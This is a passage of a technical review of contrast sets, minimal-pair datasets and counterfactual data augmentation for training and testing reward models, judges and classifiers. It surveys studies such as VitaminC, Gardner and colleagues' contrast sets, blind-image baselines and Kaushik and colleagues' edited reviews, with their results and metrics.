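| Large | VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
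| Large | FEVER + VitaminC | 96.1 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 40.3 | 90.9 |

In the paper's best-known result, the share of the small model's verdicts that flip rises from 56% to 86%. This measure is more lenient than pair consistency, because a verdict can flip without both verdicts being right. The contrasting sentences also seem to be the same kind as the rewritten FEVER evidence in VitaminC's training data, so the two adversarial tests are better evidence of transfer.

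The paper's summary reports gains of 10 points on adversarial claims and 6 on adversarial inference (ANLI). These match the results for the large model trained on VitaminC alone, which scored 20 points lower on FEVER than the model trained on FEVER. Training the large model on both datasets gained 8.4 and 4.3 points over training on FEVER alone, and lost only 0.4 points on FEVER (0.8 for the small model). Mixing the datasets is therefore better if ordinary claims also matter. Even the best ANLI score is low, given that guessing among the three labels gets about 33%.

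These experiments control for the amount of data better than the VQA v2 experiments did. All models trained for the same number of update steps, with smaller datasets repeated more often. Adding MNLI, a large set of ordinary inference examples, to FEVER raised the large model's flip rate by 6 points and lowered its accuracy on adversarial claims. Adding VitaminC instead raised the flip rate by 26 points. The researchers also trained models on mixtures of FEVER and VitaminC that each totaled 100,000 examples. Models trained on a larger share of VitaminC did better on the adversarial and symmetric tests.

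It remains unclear which property of VitaminC helped, because it differs from FEVER in its topics and the rule against copying as well as its paired evidence. A model trained on the same claims with only one evidence sentence each would show how much the pairing contributed, but none of the comparisons includes such a model.

### When the evidence contradicts what the model knows

In one of the rewritten FEVER sentences, Tim Roth is an American actor. He is actually English, and a language model trained on Wikipedia has probably learned that. To label the claims correctly, the model must accept "Tim Roth is an American actor" as supported and reject "Tim Roth is an English actor". Memorised knowledge gives the wrong answer, so such examples penalise a model for relying on it.

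Schuster, Shah and colleagues illustrate the practical need for this with the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model that relied on older training data would keep accepting the claim after her Wikipedia page had changed.

Recent language models still handle such conflicts poorly when they act as judges. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that grade answers against a supplied reference answer, and replaced that reference with a different one. The judges often failed to follow the new reference, but the problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with their existing knowledge, so they were evidently able to carry out the procedure.

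Whether a reward model should always follow the evidence depends on the task. VitaminC's labels record whether a sentence supports a claim, which is the right standard for checking a summary against its source. But if users want true answers and the source may be wrong, a reward model trained on these labels would favour answers that repeat the source's errors.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied this opposite problem in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They gave models 1,000 questions under four conditions: no added text, a misleading hint, a correct hint, and irrelevant text. The misleading hint lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1%. They then trained smaller models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B only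 on misleading hints, its accuracy with correct hints fell sharply, presumably because it had learned to distrust hints in general. Training on all four conditions in equal proportion avoided this. For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers that a misleading hint overturned fell from 35.0% to 16.3%, with no loss in the other conditions.

### Changing the number in the claim or in the source

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) uses VitaminC to test whether training on edited claims also teaches a model to notice edited evidence. Aarnes and Setty first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on claims whose numbers a program had changed, hidden or reworded, with the evidence left unchanged. The model got 97.5% right on a test of the same kind.

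They then tested it on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which the claim stayed the same and a number in the evidence changed. Pair consistency was 84.3% for the untrained model but only 54.5% for the model trained on edited claims. For example, the trained model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the figure in the evidence was "$24.9 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close. That was enough for its training data, because the edits there moved the claim's number away from the one in the evidence. A prompt that explained this mistake recovered only about half of the drop.

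Training on 16,000 VitaminC examples instead raised pair consistency to 96.6%, but the model was only 80.9% accurate on the edited claims. A model trained on both kinds of data did best on both tests, with 97.2% pair consistency on VitaminC and 98.2% accuracy on edited claims.

Aarnes and Setty conclude that robustness to edited claims and robustness to edited evidence are separate abilities. Their results support using both kinds of data, but the cause of those results is less certain because the datasets also differ in other ways. VitaminC's claims often give a bound, such as "more than 5 million", and its evidence has a median length of 26 words, compared with 535 in the edited-claim data. Training on edited claims that contain bounds might have prevented many of the errors.

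The untrained model was also better than its score suggests, because about 6% of its responses had no readable verdict and counted as errors. On the rest, it was 96.7% accurate, close to the 98.1% of the model trained on VitaminC. However, it used several hundred tokens of reasoning per claim, while the trained model gave only a verdict.

The study also describes a problem that anyone reusing such data could face. The researchers' usual software removed examples with duplicate claims, which would have deleted one example from nearly every pair and left 7,987 of the 16,000. They changed it to remove an example only if another had the same claim and label.

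### Reward models for documents

A developer could turn VitaminC into preference data with little extra work. Given the old Prius sentence, the "less than 5 million" claim should score higher than the "more than 5 million" claim, and given the new sentence, the order should reverse. Comparing the same claim under each sentence would give same-text pairs. But no published reward model or judge appears to have been trained on document-swapped preference pairs, in which the candidate answers stay the same and the preference reverses when the document changes.

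Existing datasets for document-based reward models usually compare two answers given the same document. *OpenGenAlign* (2025), for example, compares answers against one set of retrieved passages, mainly on faithfulness and comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues keep both answers and change the context, but the correct answer wins in all four conditions, so a scorer that ignores the context can rank every pair correctly.

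*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares one text with and without a document, but it uses the comparison to calculate a reward and does not train a reward model. The system rewards a language model for quoting useful passages as it reasons. A second, frozen model measures how predictable each quotation is, first on its own and then given the question and document. The reward is the proportion by which the question and document reduce the frozen model's uncertainty, so a quotation gets little reward just for being predictable without them. This reward measures whether the quotation is tied to the document, and a separate reward covers whether the final answer is right.

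The closest match is a dataset that Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They gave four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with several sets of passages, only some of which included the supporting passage. The dataset ranks an attempt to answer above a refusal when the supporting passage is present, and below it when the passage is missing. The preferred behaviour reverses with the evidence, as in a crossed set, but the models wrote new answers for each set of passages, so the answers' wording differs too.

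That difference allowed a shortcut based on length, because refusals tend to be much shorter than answers. Training Ministral-8B on the original pairs with DPO raised its accuracy on 156 test pairs only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote refusals and other responses to make their lengths more similar, the same kind of training produced 81.8% accuracy. Some of this gain could come from the style of the rewritten responses, which a text-only scorer might detect.

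Improvement on a test of yes/no questions about US housing law is harder to explain by style. Before training, Ministral-8B preferred "yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions with the answer "yes" and 0.3% of those with the answer "no". After training on the legal data and a general set of document-based preferences, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions, which raised the average of the two rates from 50.2% to 67.4%. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points in overall accuracy on the same test.

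## Contrast sets: small expert edits used as a test

VQA v2 and VitaminC contain hundreds of thousands of minimal pairs because their builders wanted enough to train on, but testing a model takes far fewer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders should also slightly edit some of their test items so that the correct label changes. An item and its edited versions make up a contrast set, and a model passes the set only if it gets every member right.

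### Editing the test items

Ordinary test sets tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does, in either the training set or the test set. A model can therefore rely on those words without lowering its test score.

Gardner and colleagues instead check what happens close to individual test items. They define the local decision boundary around an item x as the set

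{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where x′ is any possible input, y′ is its correct label, d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. A model has contrast consistency on a set if it labels every member correctly. The share of sets on which it does so is pair consistency. There is no agreed formula for d when the inputs are sentences, so the researchers left it to experts to judge which edits were small.

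They also advise against using a model's answers to guide the editing. Editors who can see which edits a model gets wrong will tend to collect that model's particular mistakes, which makes the test less useful for judging other models.

In a contrast set, the edits change the correct answer, and a model typically fails by keeping its original answer. Adversarial examples are instead inputs altered so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not.

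One of the edited datasets was NLVR2, in which a model sees two photos and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. One original sentence correctly states that two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly coloured" to "differently coloured" makes it false. The editors also made the original sentence false by replacing a photo with a similar one from the web.

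This is not a crossed set, because the sentence about cats has no matching photo of cats. A text-only model that happened to rate chow dogs as more likely than cats would get both versions right. When the photo is replaced instead, a text-only model cannot get both versions right, because the same sentence needs two different answers.

### Results on the edited items

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For each dataset, they tested a model that was then at or near the state of the art and had been trained only on the original data. The table gives results for six of the datasets, in percent. For DROP, the first two figures include partial credit.

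| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
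| UD English | Find which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items could simply have been harder. To check, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. On film reviews, their score fell from 94.3% to 93.9%, while the model's fell by 9.6 points.

The last row of the table shows an example of a fixed preference. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the model's errors on the original and edited sentences had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of sets (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right in 17.3%, because it tended to choose the same word whatever came after "with". A scorer that always prefers "two dogs" makes the same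 kind of error. For the film reviews, independent errors would give 79%, close to the observed 77.8%.

These models are old, and strong language models can now solve some of these tests. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes a contrast set for detecting misogyny in text that mixes Hindi and English, where the same slur may be an insult in one sentence and a quotation in another. Small classical models were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs, but a strong language model with a suitable prompt labelled all 416 items correctly.

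### What the edits cost

An edit took one to three minutes for most of the ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items. Gardner and colleagues summarise this as about a person-week, but the time per edit varied widely. Three people made and checked 947 DROP items in about 16 hours, or one minute each. For NLVR2, changing a sentence took about 30 seconds and finding a new photo about two minutes. The 588 film reviews took about 70 hours, or seven minutes each, because the whole review had to stay coherent after its verdict changed. The grammar edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change and every new sentence needed fresh annotation.

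The editors were researchers who knew the tasks well, and Gardner and colleagues recommend against using crowd workers. Even at one to three minutes per edit, experts would need between 3,250 and 9,750 hours to make 195,000 edits, the number of second photos in VQA v2's training set.

### Two cautions

Contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", in Gardner and colleagues' phrase. A model that fails one is wrong somewhere near the original item, but passing doesn't show that it is right everywhere nearby, because editors cannot cover every small change. A model might answer correctly when the chow dogs become cats and when two dogs become three, but not when the dogs turn back to back. Adding an item to a set can only lower consistency, so measured consistency is best read as an upper limit.

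The other caution is that training on similar sets could teach a model new easy rules, which is why Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data. Suppose the NLVR2 editors often changed "at least one" to "exactly one", and the new sentence was usually false. A model trained on their edits could learn to label any sentence with "exactly one" as false. It would then do well on further edits by the same people without checking the photos.

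Training on one kind of edit can make a model worse at another, as happened in Aarnes and Setty's experiment with edited numbers. Training on human edits has had both benefits and drawbacks. Anyone who trains a reward model on minimal pairs should test it on pairs made by other people or by a different method.

### Pair consistency for reward models

In each crossed set, a text-only scorer gets exactly one of the two same-evidence pairs right, so its accuracy is 50% but it never gets both. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors does so 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

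Errors on the two pairs in a set are often not independent. If the two margins add up to a positive number, as they do when c favours the matching combinations, at least one margin must be positive, so the scorer never gets both pairs wrong. At 80% accuracy, such a scorer gets one pair wrong in 40% of the sets and both right in the other 60%, so its pair consistency is 60%. A scorer with the same accuracy that always gets both pairs right or both wrong has 80% pair consistency.

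It therefore helps to count sets with one pair right separately from sets with none right. If one pair is right, the model's preference for a text was at least as strong as the effect of the evidence. If none is right, the evidence pushed the scores the wrong way, as it would if the model mistook three dogs for two.

*Winoground* (2022) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image, using all four image-caption pairs in each crossed set. Its text score counts the sets in which the model picks the right caption for both images, and its image score counts those in which it picks the right image for both captions. The group score requires both. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4 for the text and image scores and 1/6 for the group score. The group level is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 because the four comparisons share the same four scores. The two matching pairs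 must score highest, and there are six ways to choose the top two of four.

A reward model can have a perfect text score and a poor image score, because the part of its reward that depends only on the photo affects only the image score. The image score therefore matters for reward models that filter answers about many different photos.

### Removing the image

Most existing benchmarks don't come in pairs, so researchers commonly run a blind baseline, asking the same questions with the image removed. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that the image added less than five points to the accuracy of six models that judge other models' answers.

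A blind score is hard to interpret if guessing already earns many of the points. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct for this with what they call chance-corrected blind retention:

(accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

A value of 0 means the model does no better than chance without the image, and a value of 1 means it does as well without the image as with it. For multiple-choice questions, chance is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy and chance are in percent.

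| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, have similar raw ratios. After the correction, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two-thirds on MathVerse.

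The corrected figure is unstable when the model is barely better than chance with the image. BLINK's 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45. On another set of questions, InternVL3-9B beat chance by only 2.6 points, and its corrected figure was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. The figure also depends on the chance level used. For HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, it is 0.79 if chance is 0 and −0.26 if chance is 50%.

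Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when images were missing. This figure is not corrected for chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a raw ratio of 0.67. Correcting for chance reduces the ratio to 0.52, which is still high.

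The wording of a blind test changes its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Telling a model that the image is missing can therefore make a blind test underestimate how much the model gets from the text.

One correct answer without the image is weak evidence that a question's text reveals the answer. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On five-option questions, three models guessing independently at random would remove about half (1 − 0.8³). Repeated runs help separate lucky guesses from real textual cues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6-astra, with the images and video removed, passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three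 attempts but only 4 in all three.

A blind baseline detects questions that a model can answer from text alone, but it doesn't detect when a model uses the image only to identify the object. For example, a model may need the photo to identify a banana, but then answer "yellow" without checking the colour. The model's accuracy falls without the photo, so it appears to use the evidence.

A model's accuracy can drop without the image even if the model learned its skill without images. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain grey canvas in place of each diagram. When tested with real diagrams, the version trained on diagrams gained 23.8 points in accuracy and the version trained on grey canvases gained 12.5. Neither gained more than 4 points when the test diagrams were missing. About half of the improvement therefore depended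 on having diagrams in the test but not on having seen them in training.

### Changing the image

Counterfactual images can reveal when a model answers "yellow" for every banana, regardless of what the image shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, PriVE-Bench, with 1,469 edited images in five areas: missing object parts, counting, fashion logos, everyday objects and brain scans. Each edit contradicts what is normally true, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird. The benchmark sorts answers into correct, biased (the answer that would normally be true) and other.

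GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell from 81.3% to 31.6%. Nearly all of the errors on edited images were biased answers, which made up 51.3% of GPT-5's answers and 66.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish biased answers from random mistakes.

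The prompts drew attention to what is normally true before asking the question, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would make these errors with neutral wording. The edits may also have left visible traces, and a language model that could not see the images graded many of the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

PriVE-Bench scores original and edited images separately. Ye and colleagues instead report pair consistency, on 600 pairs of plots in which moving one labelled point changes the answer. In two long training runs on real geometry diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-3B became worse at locating a point, but its accuracy on geometry problems did not reveal this. That accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while pair consistency on the plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

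### Ignoring the change or failing to see it

A model can fail on an edited image because it didn't use the image or because it couldn't detect the change. In PriVE-Bench, adding an enlarged view of the relevant area raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, so at least some of its errors came from missing a detail. Most of the open models gained nothing from enlarged or cropped views.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) study this ambiguity for judges and reward models in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. They take correct reasoning about an image and change one visual claim to make it false, then edit the image to make that claim true. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict on the altered text. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after the image edit, minus the share that change when the image is only re-encoded.

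Khanbayov and Kurban pair the grounding score with a detection test on the unedited image, which measures how often the judge scores the correct reasoning above the altered version. Gemini-3.5-Flash had a grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 0.87, averaged over four datasets. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to score reasoning steps, got 0.57 and 0.85. Under their assumptions, the gap between the two measures consists of edits that the judge failed to read and verdicts that changed for no good reason. An auditor who saw only the grounding score would underestimate how well these judges read ordinary images.

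Khanbayov and Kurban's clearest example is Llama-3.2-Vision, which had a detection rate of 1.00 and a grounding score of 0.00 on 22 science questions. They interpret this to mean that the judge uses the image but can't read the edits. But a text-only scorer that recognised the false claims by their wording would produce the same two numbers. They rule this out by assuming that the true and false claims are equally plausible as text. Repeating the detection test without the image would check that assumption, since a text-only scorer would still get every pair right.

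## Counterfactually augmented text: what training on human edits gained and cost

Gardner and colleagues kept their edited examples out of the training data, but other researchers have trained on such edits. This method, called counterfactual augmentation, adds minimally edited copies of examples, with their changed labels, to the training set. In the best-known attempt, *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and inference examples.

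The film reviews have no separate evidence, since the classifier only decides whether a review is positive. The inference examples are closer to a reward model's task because each pairs a sentence of evidence (the premise) with a sentence to judge (the hypothesis). The classifier decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

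### Paying people to flip a label

Workers had to edit each review so that the opposite verdict applied, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They turned "fantastic" into "supposed to be fantastic", put sarcastic quotation marks around praise, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one per review, which left 1,707 for training.

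For natural language inference, the researchers took 2,500 examples from SNLI. Workers wrote two edited versions of each hypothesis and two of each premise, one for each label the original didn't have, and left the other sentence unchanged. Each example therefore became five. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had about 1,700 originals and 6,700 edits.

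713 workers took part, and the final data includes edits by 518 of them. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise an inference sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778.14 in total.

### Film reviews

The table gives accuracy in percent for a linear model that weighs individual words, and for BERT.

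| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

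When trained on only the original or only the edited reviews, the linear model did little better than chance on the other version. In the original reviews, "horror" is associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors reversed the verdict but kept the genre, so the edited reviews have the opposite associations. In the combined data, each word is equally common under both verdicts, so neither predicts the verdict, just as the text part of a score cancels in a crossed set.

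Replacing half of BERT's 3,400 training reviews with edited reviews lowered its score by 1.7 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on edited ones. Adding the edited reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones raised its score on edited reviews by 5.6 points without lowering it on ordinary reviews.

The same workers wrote the training and test edits, so results on text from other sources are better evidence. Training on the half-and-half mixture also gave higher accuracy there than training on 3,400 ordinary reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three datasets. BERT scored 85.1% with the mixture against 80.0% with ordinary reviews on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

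### Editing the answer or the evidence

The inference results separate edits to the text from edits to the evidence. All the figures are for BERT, in percent.

| Training examples | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
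| 8,300, original and both edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on edited hypotheses gave 47.4% accuracy when the premise changed, while training on edited premises gave 66.3%. Aarnes and Setty found a similar gap between edited claims and edited evidence. In the last row, training on sixty times as much ordinary data produced the best score on edited hypotheses, but on edited premises it was still ten points behind training on the 8,300 mixed examples. More ordinary data was therefore a worse substitute for edits to the evidence than for edits to the hypothesis.

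A baseline that sees only the hypotheses helps explain why. Kaushik and colleagues trained such a classifier on all 500,000 examples. It got 69.0% right on the original test but only 15.4% on edited premises, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Each hypothesis in that test has two edited premises, one for each label it didn't originally have. Because the classifier can't see the premise, it gives the same answer every time. An answer that was right originally is therefore wrong for both edits, while one that was wrong originally is right for one of them. With an original accuracy of 69%, the expected accuracy on edited premises is (1 − 0.69) / 2, or 15.5%.

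### The same number of ordinary examples

Kaushik and colleagues tested transfer to other datasets only for reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested it for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited (the seeds). They repeated each training run 20 times with varied settings, drew five different samples of the ordinary examples, and compared median accuracy on MNLI, which covers a wider range of sources than SNLI.

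The augmented data beat the seeds but did no better than the ordinary data. One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of its original, so it adds little new language. The ordinary set contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the augmented set 42,500 and the seeds 21,500.

On a test of negation, models trained on the augmented data did worse than models trained on either alternative. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged but introduces a word that often signals contradiction in SNLI. Models trained on the 1,700 seeds alone did better, so adding the 6,600 extra examples hurt performance on this test.

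The tie on MNLI is weaker evidence against augmentation than it looks, because MNLI has some of the same shortcuts as SNLI. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) collected 8,500 new examples from Wikipedia under MNLI's instructions. A model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 52.2% on MNLI, against about 33% for guessing. A model that stops using these shortcuts therefore loses some points on MNLI. This doesn't explain the negation result, because that test penalises the shortcut.

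### Features that nobody edited

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) attribute the mixed results to what editors leave unchanged. Suppose a premise describes two children eating a pizza. An editor flips the label of "The two children near the lady are eating something" by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple model that weighs individual words learns from this pair to use only the verb, and it will miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

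In their toy model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is y times a fixed strength, plus random noise. Valid features keep this relation to the label in all data, while shortcuts may lose it in new data. A linear model fitted by least squares uses both, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

An ideal edit flips the label, moves every valid feature to its typical value for the other label, and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. In the combined data, the shortcuts then have the same average under both labels, so the model gives them zero weight. But it also gives zero weight to any valid feature that the editor didn't change.

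Joshi and He measure the damage as the average squared gap between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model, on data where the shortcuts are uninformative. Let the noise have variance 1, let the squared strengths of the valid features add up to 1, and likewise those of the shortcuts. If the edited features account for a share *a* of the valid total, solving the least-squares problem gives

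error without edits = 1/6, error with edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

When editors change everything relevant, *a* is 1 and the error is zero. When they change a quarter of it, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a model trained without edits. The two errors are equal at *a* = 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to 1/2.

To look for the effect in real data, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type. They trained RoBERTa either on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type or on 1,400 ordinary examples, and tested it on edits of several types. The table shows accuracy in percent.

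| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions gained 4.4 points on insertions and lost 14.3 on negation. The broadest type, phrase replacement, did the least damage elsewhere.

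A parallel experiment on BoolQ had less negative results. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit tested, including changed numbers, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Edits made up only 7% of that training set, so the model could still learn what they left out from the ordinary questions.

When Joshi and He held the inference set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose. With every type included, training on the edits gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of ordinary data. This advantage disappeared above roughly 2,000 examples, presumably because further edits mostly repeated the same few types. The advantage also shrank with better pretraining. On MNLI, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse with the edits (70.0% against 73.8%).

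### How edits strengthened a shortcut

The edits also made one of SNLI's known shortcuts stronger. Most hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions among the seeds, and the edits increased that proportion. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MNLI examples that have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

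This can happen because the five examples made from each seed don't form complete crossed sets. The original hypothesis appears with three premises and takes all three labels, so its wording doesn't predict the label. Each edited hypothesis appears only with the original premise and has only one label. If workers often create contradictions by adding "not", the data has no examples to offset the association between "not" and contradiction. Removing that association would require also pairing each new hypothesis with a premise edited to make it true.

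A reward model should be less likely than a classifier to lose what it has learned about unedited features. If its score is a weighted sum of features, a feature with the same value in both versions of an answer cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the pair doesn't change that feature's weight. A classifier treats the two versions as separate examples with opposite labels, which pulls the weight towards zero. In a neural network the features share parameters, so the protection is only partial. It also doesn't cover an added "not", which differs between the two versions and so affects the loss directly.

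### Using the pairs in the loss

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel also applied their extra loss for paired examples, which they call gradient supervision, to Kaushik and colleagues' edits. For an example x1 and its edited partner x2, both represented as vectors, this loss is

1 − cos(g, x2 − x1),

where g is the gradient of the model's output at x1, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The loss is zero when that direction points straight at the edited version. Computing it takes two extra backward passes through the network for each mini-batch.

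This raised accuracy on original film reviews from 82.0% to 83.8%, and on edited ones from 88.7% to 91.2%, compared with adding the same edits in the usual way. Accuracy on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews rose by 0.8 to 2.3 points. When the researchers paired reviews at random, accuracy on the film reviews fell to about chance, so the correct pairs were essential there.

The inference results are less convincing. Adding edits in the usual way lowered accuracy on MNLI from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. But gradient supervision with random pairs reached 45.7%, so most of the recovery did not depend on pairing the examples correctly. The models were also small. RoBERTa scored 70% or more on MNLI in Joshi and He's experiments.

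### More varied edits

If narrow edits are the problem, a language model might supply wider ones. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) trained a search system to find sentences with the opposite verdict to a given review in a large collection of reviews. They then asked GPT-3 to edit the original review using words from those sentences. Accuracy on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, was 90.8% with 1,700 of these edits in the training data, 88.2% with the same number of human edits, 88.4% with GPT-3 edits made without the search, and 84.6% with no edits.

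Human edits still did better than machine edits on Gardner and colleagues' film-review contrast set, with 86.7% against 84.6%. The machine edits also changed far more of each review, and about 41% of a sample of 100 were faulty. They helped anyway, which suggests that variety can make up for a good deal of label noise, at least when edits are a small minority of the training set.

For natural language inference, Dixit and colleagues compared 9,500 machine edits as training data with a similar number of examples from WaNLI, a dataset that isn't built from minimal pairs. Neither was clearly better. The edits gave a higher score on HANS, which penalises reliance on shared words (72.6% against 70.9%), but WaNLI gave a higher score on SNLI (84.9% against 84.3%).

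*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) used a looser method for question answering. The researchers took passages that a search system had wrongly retrieved for a question and had a language model write a new question that each passage did answer. They kept a new question if at least five of six models gave the intended answer. Adding 90,000 of these to 90,000 ordinary questions raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 35.9% to 42.9%, while adding 90,000 machine-written questions about unrelated passages lowered it to 32.6%. Because the question, passage and answer all changed together, the result is better evidence for training on near-miss passages than for training on minimal edits.

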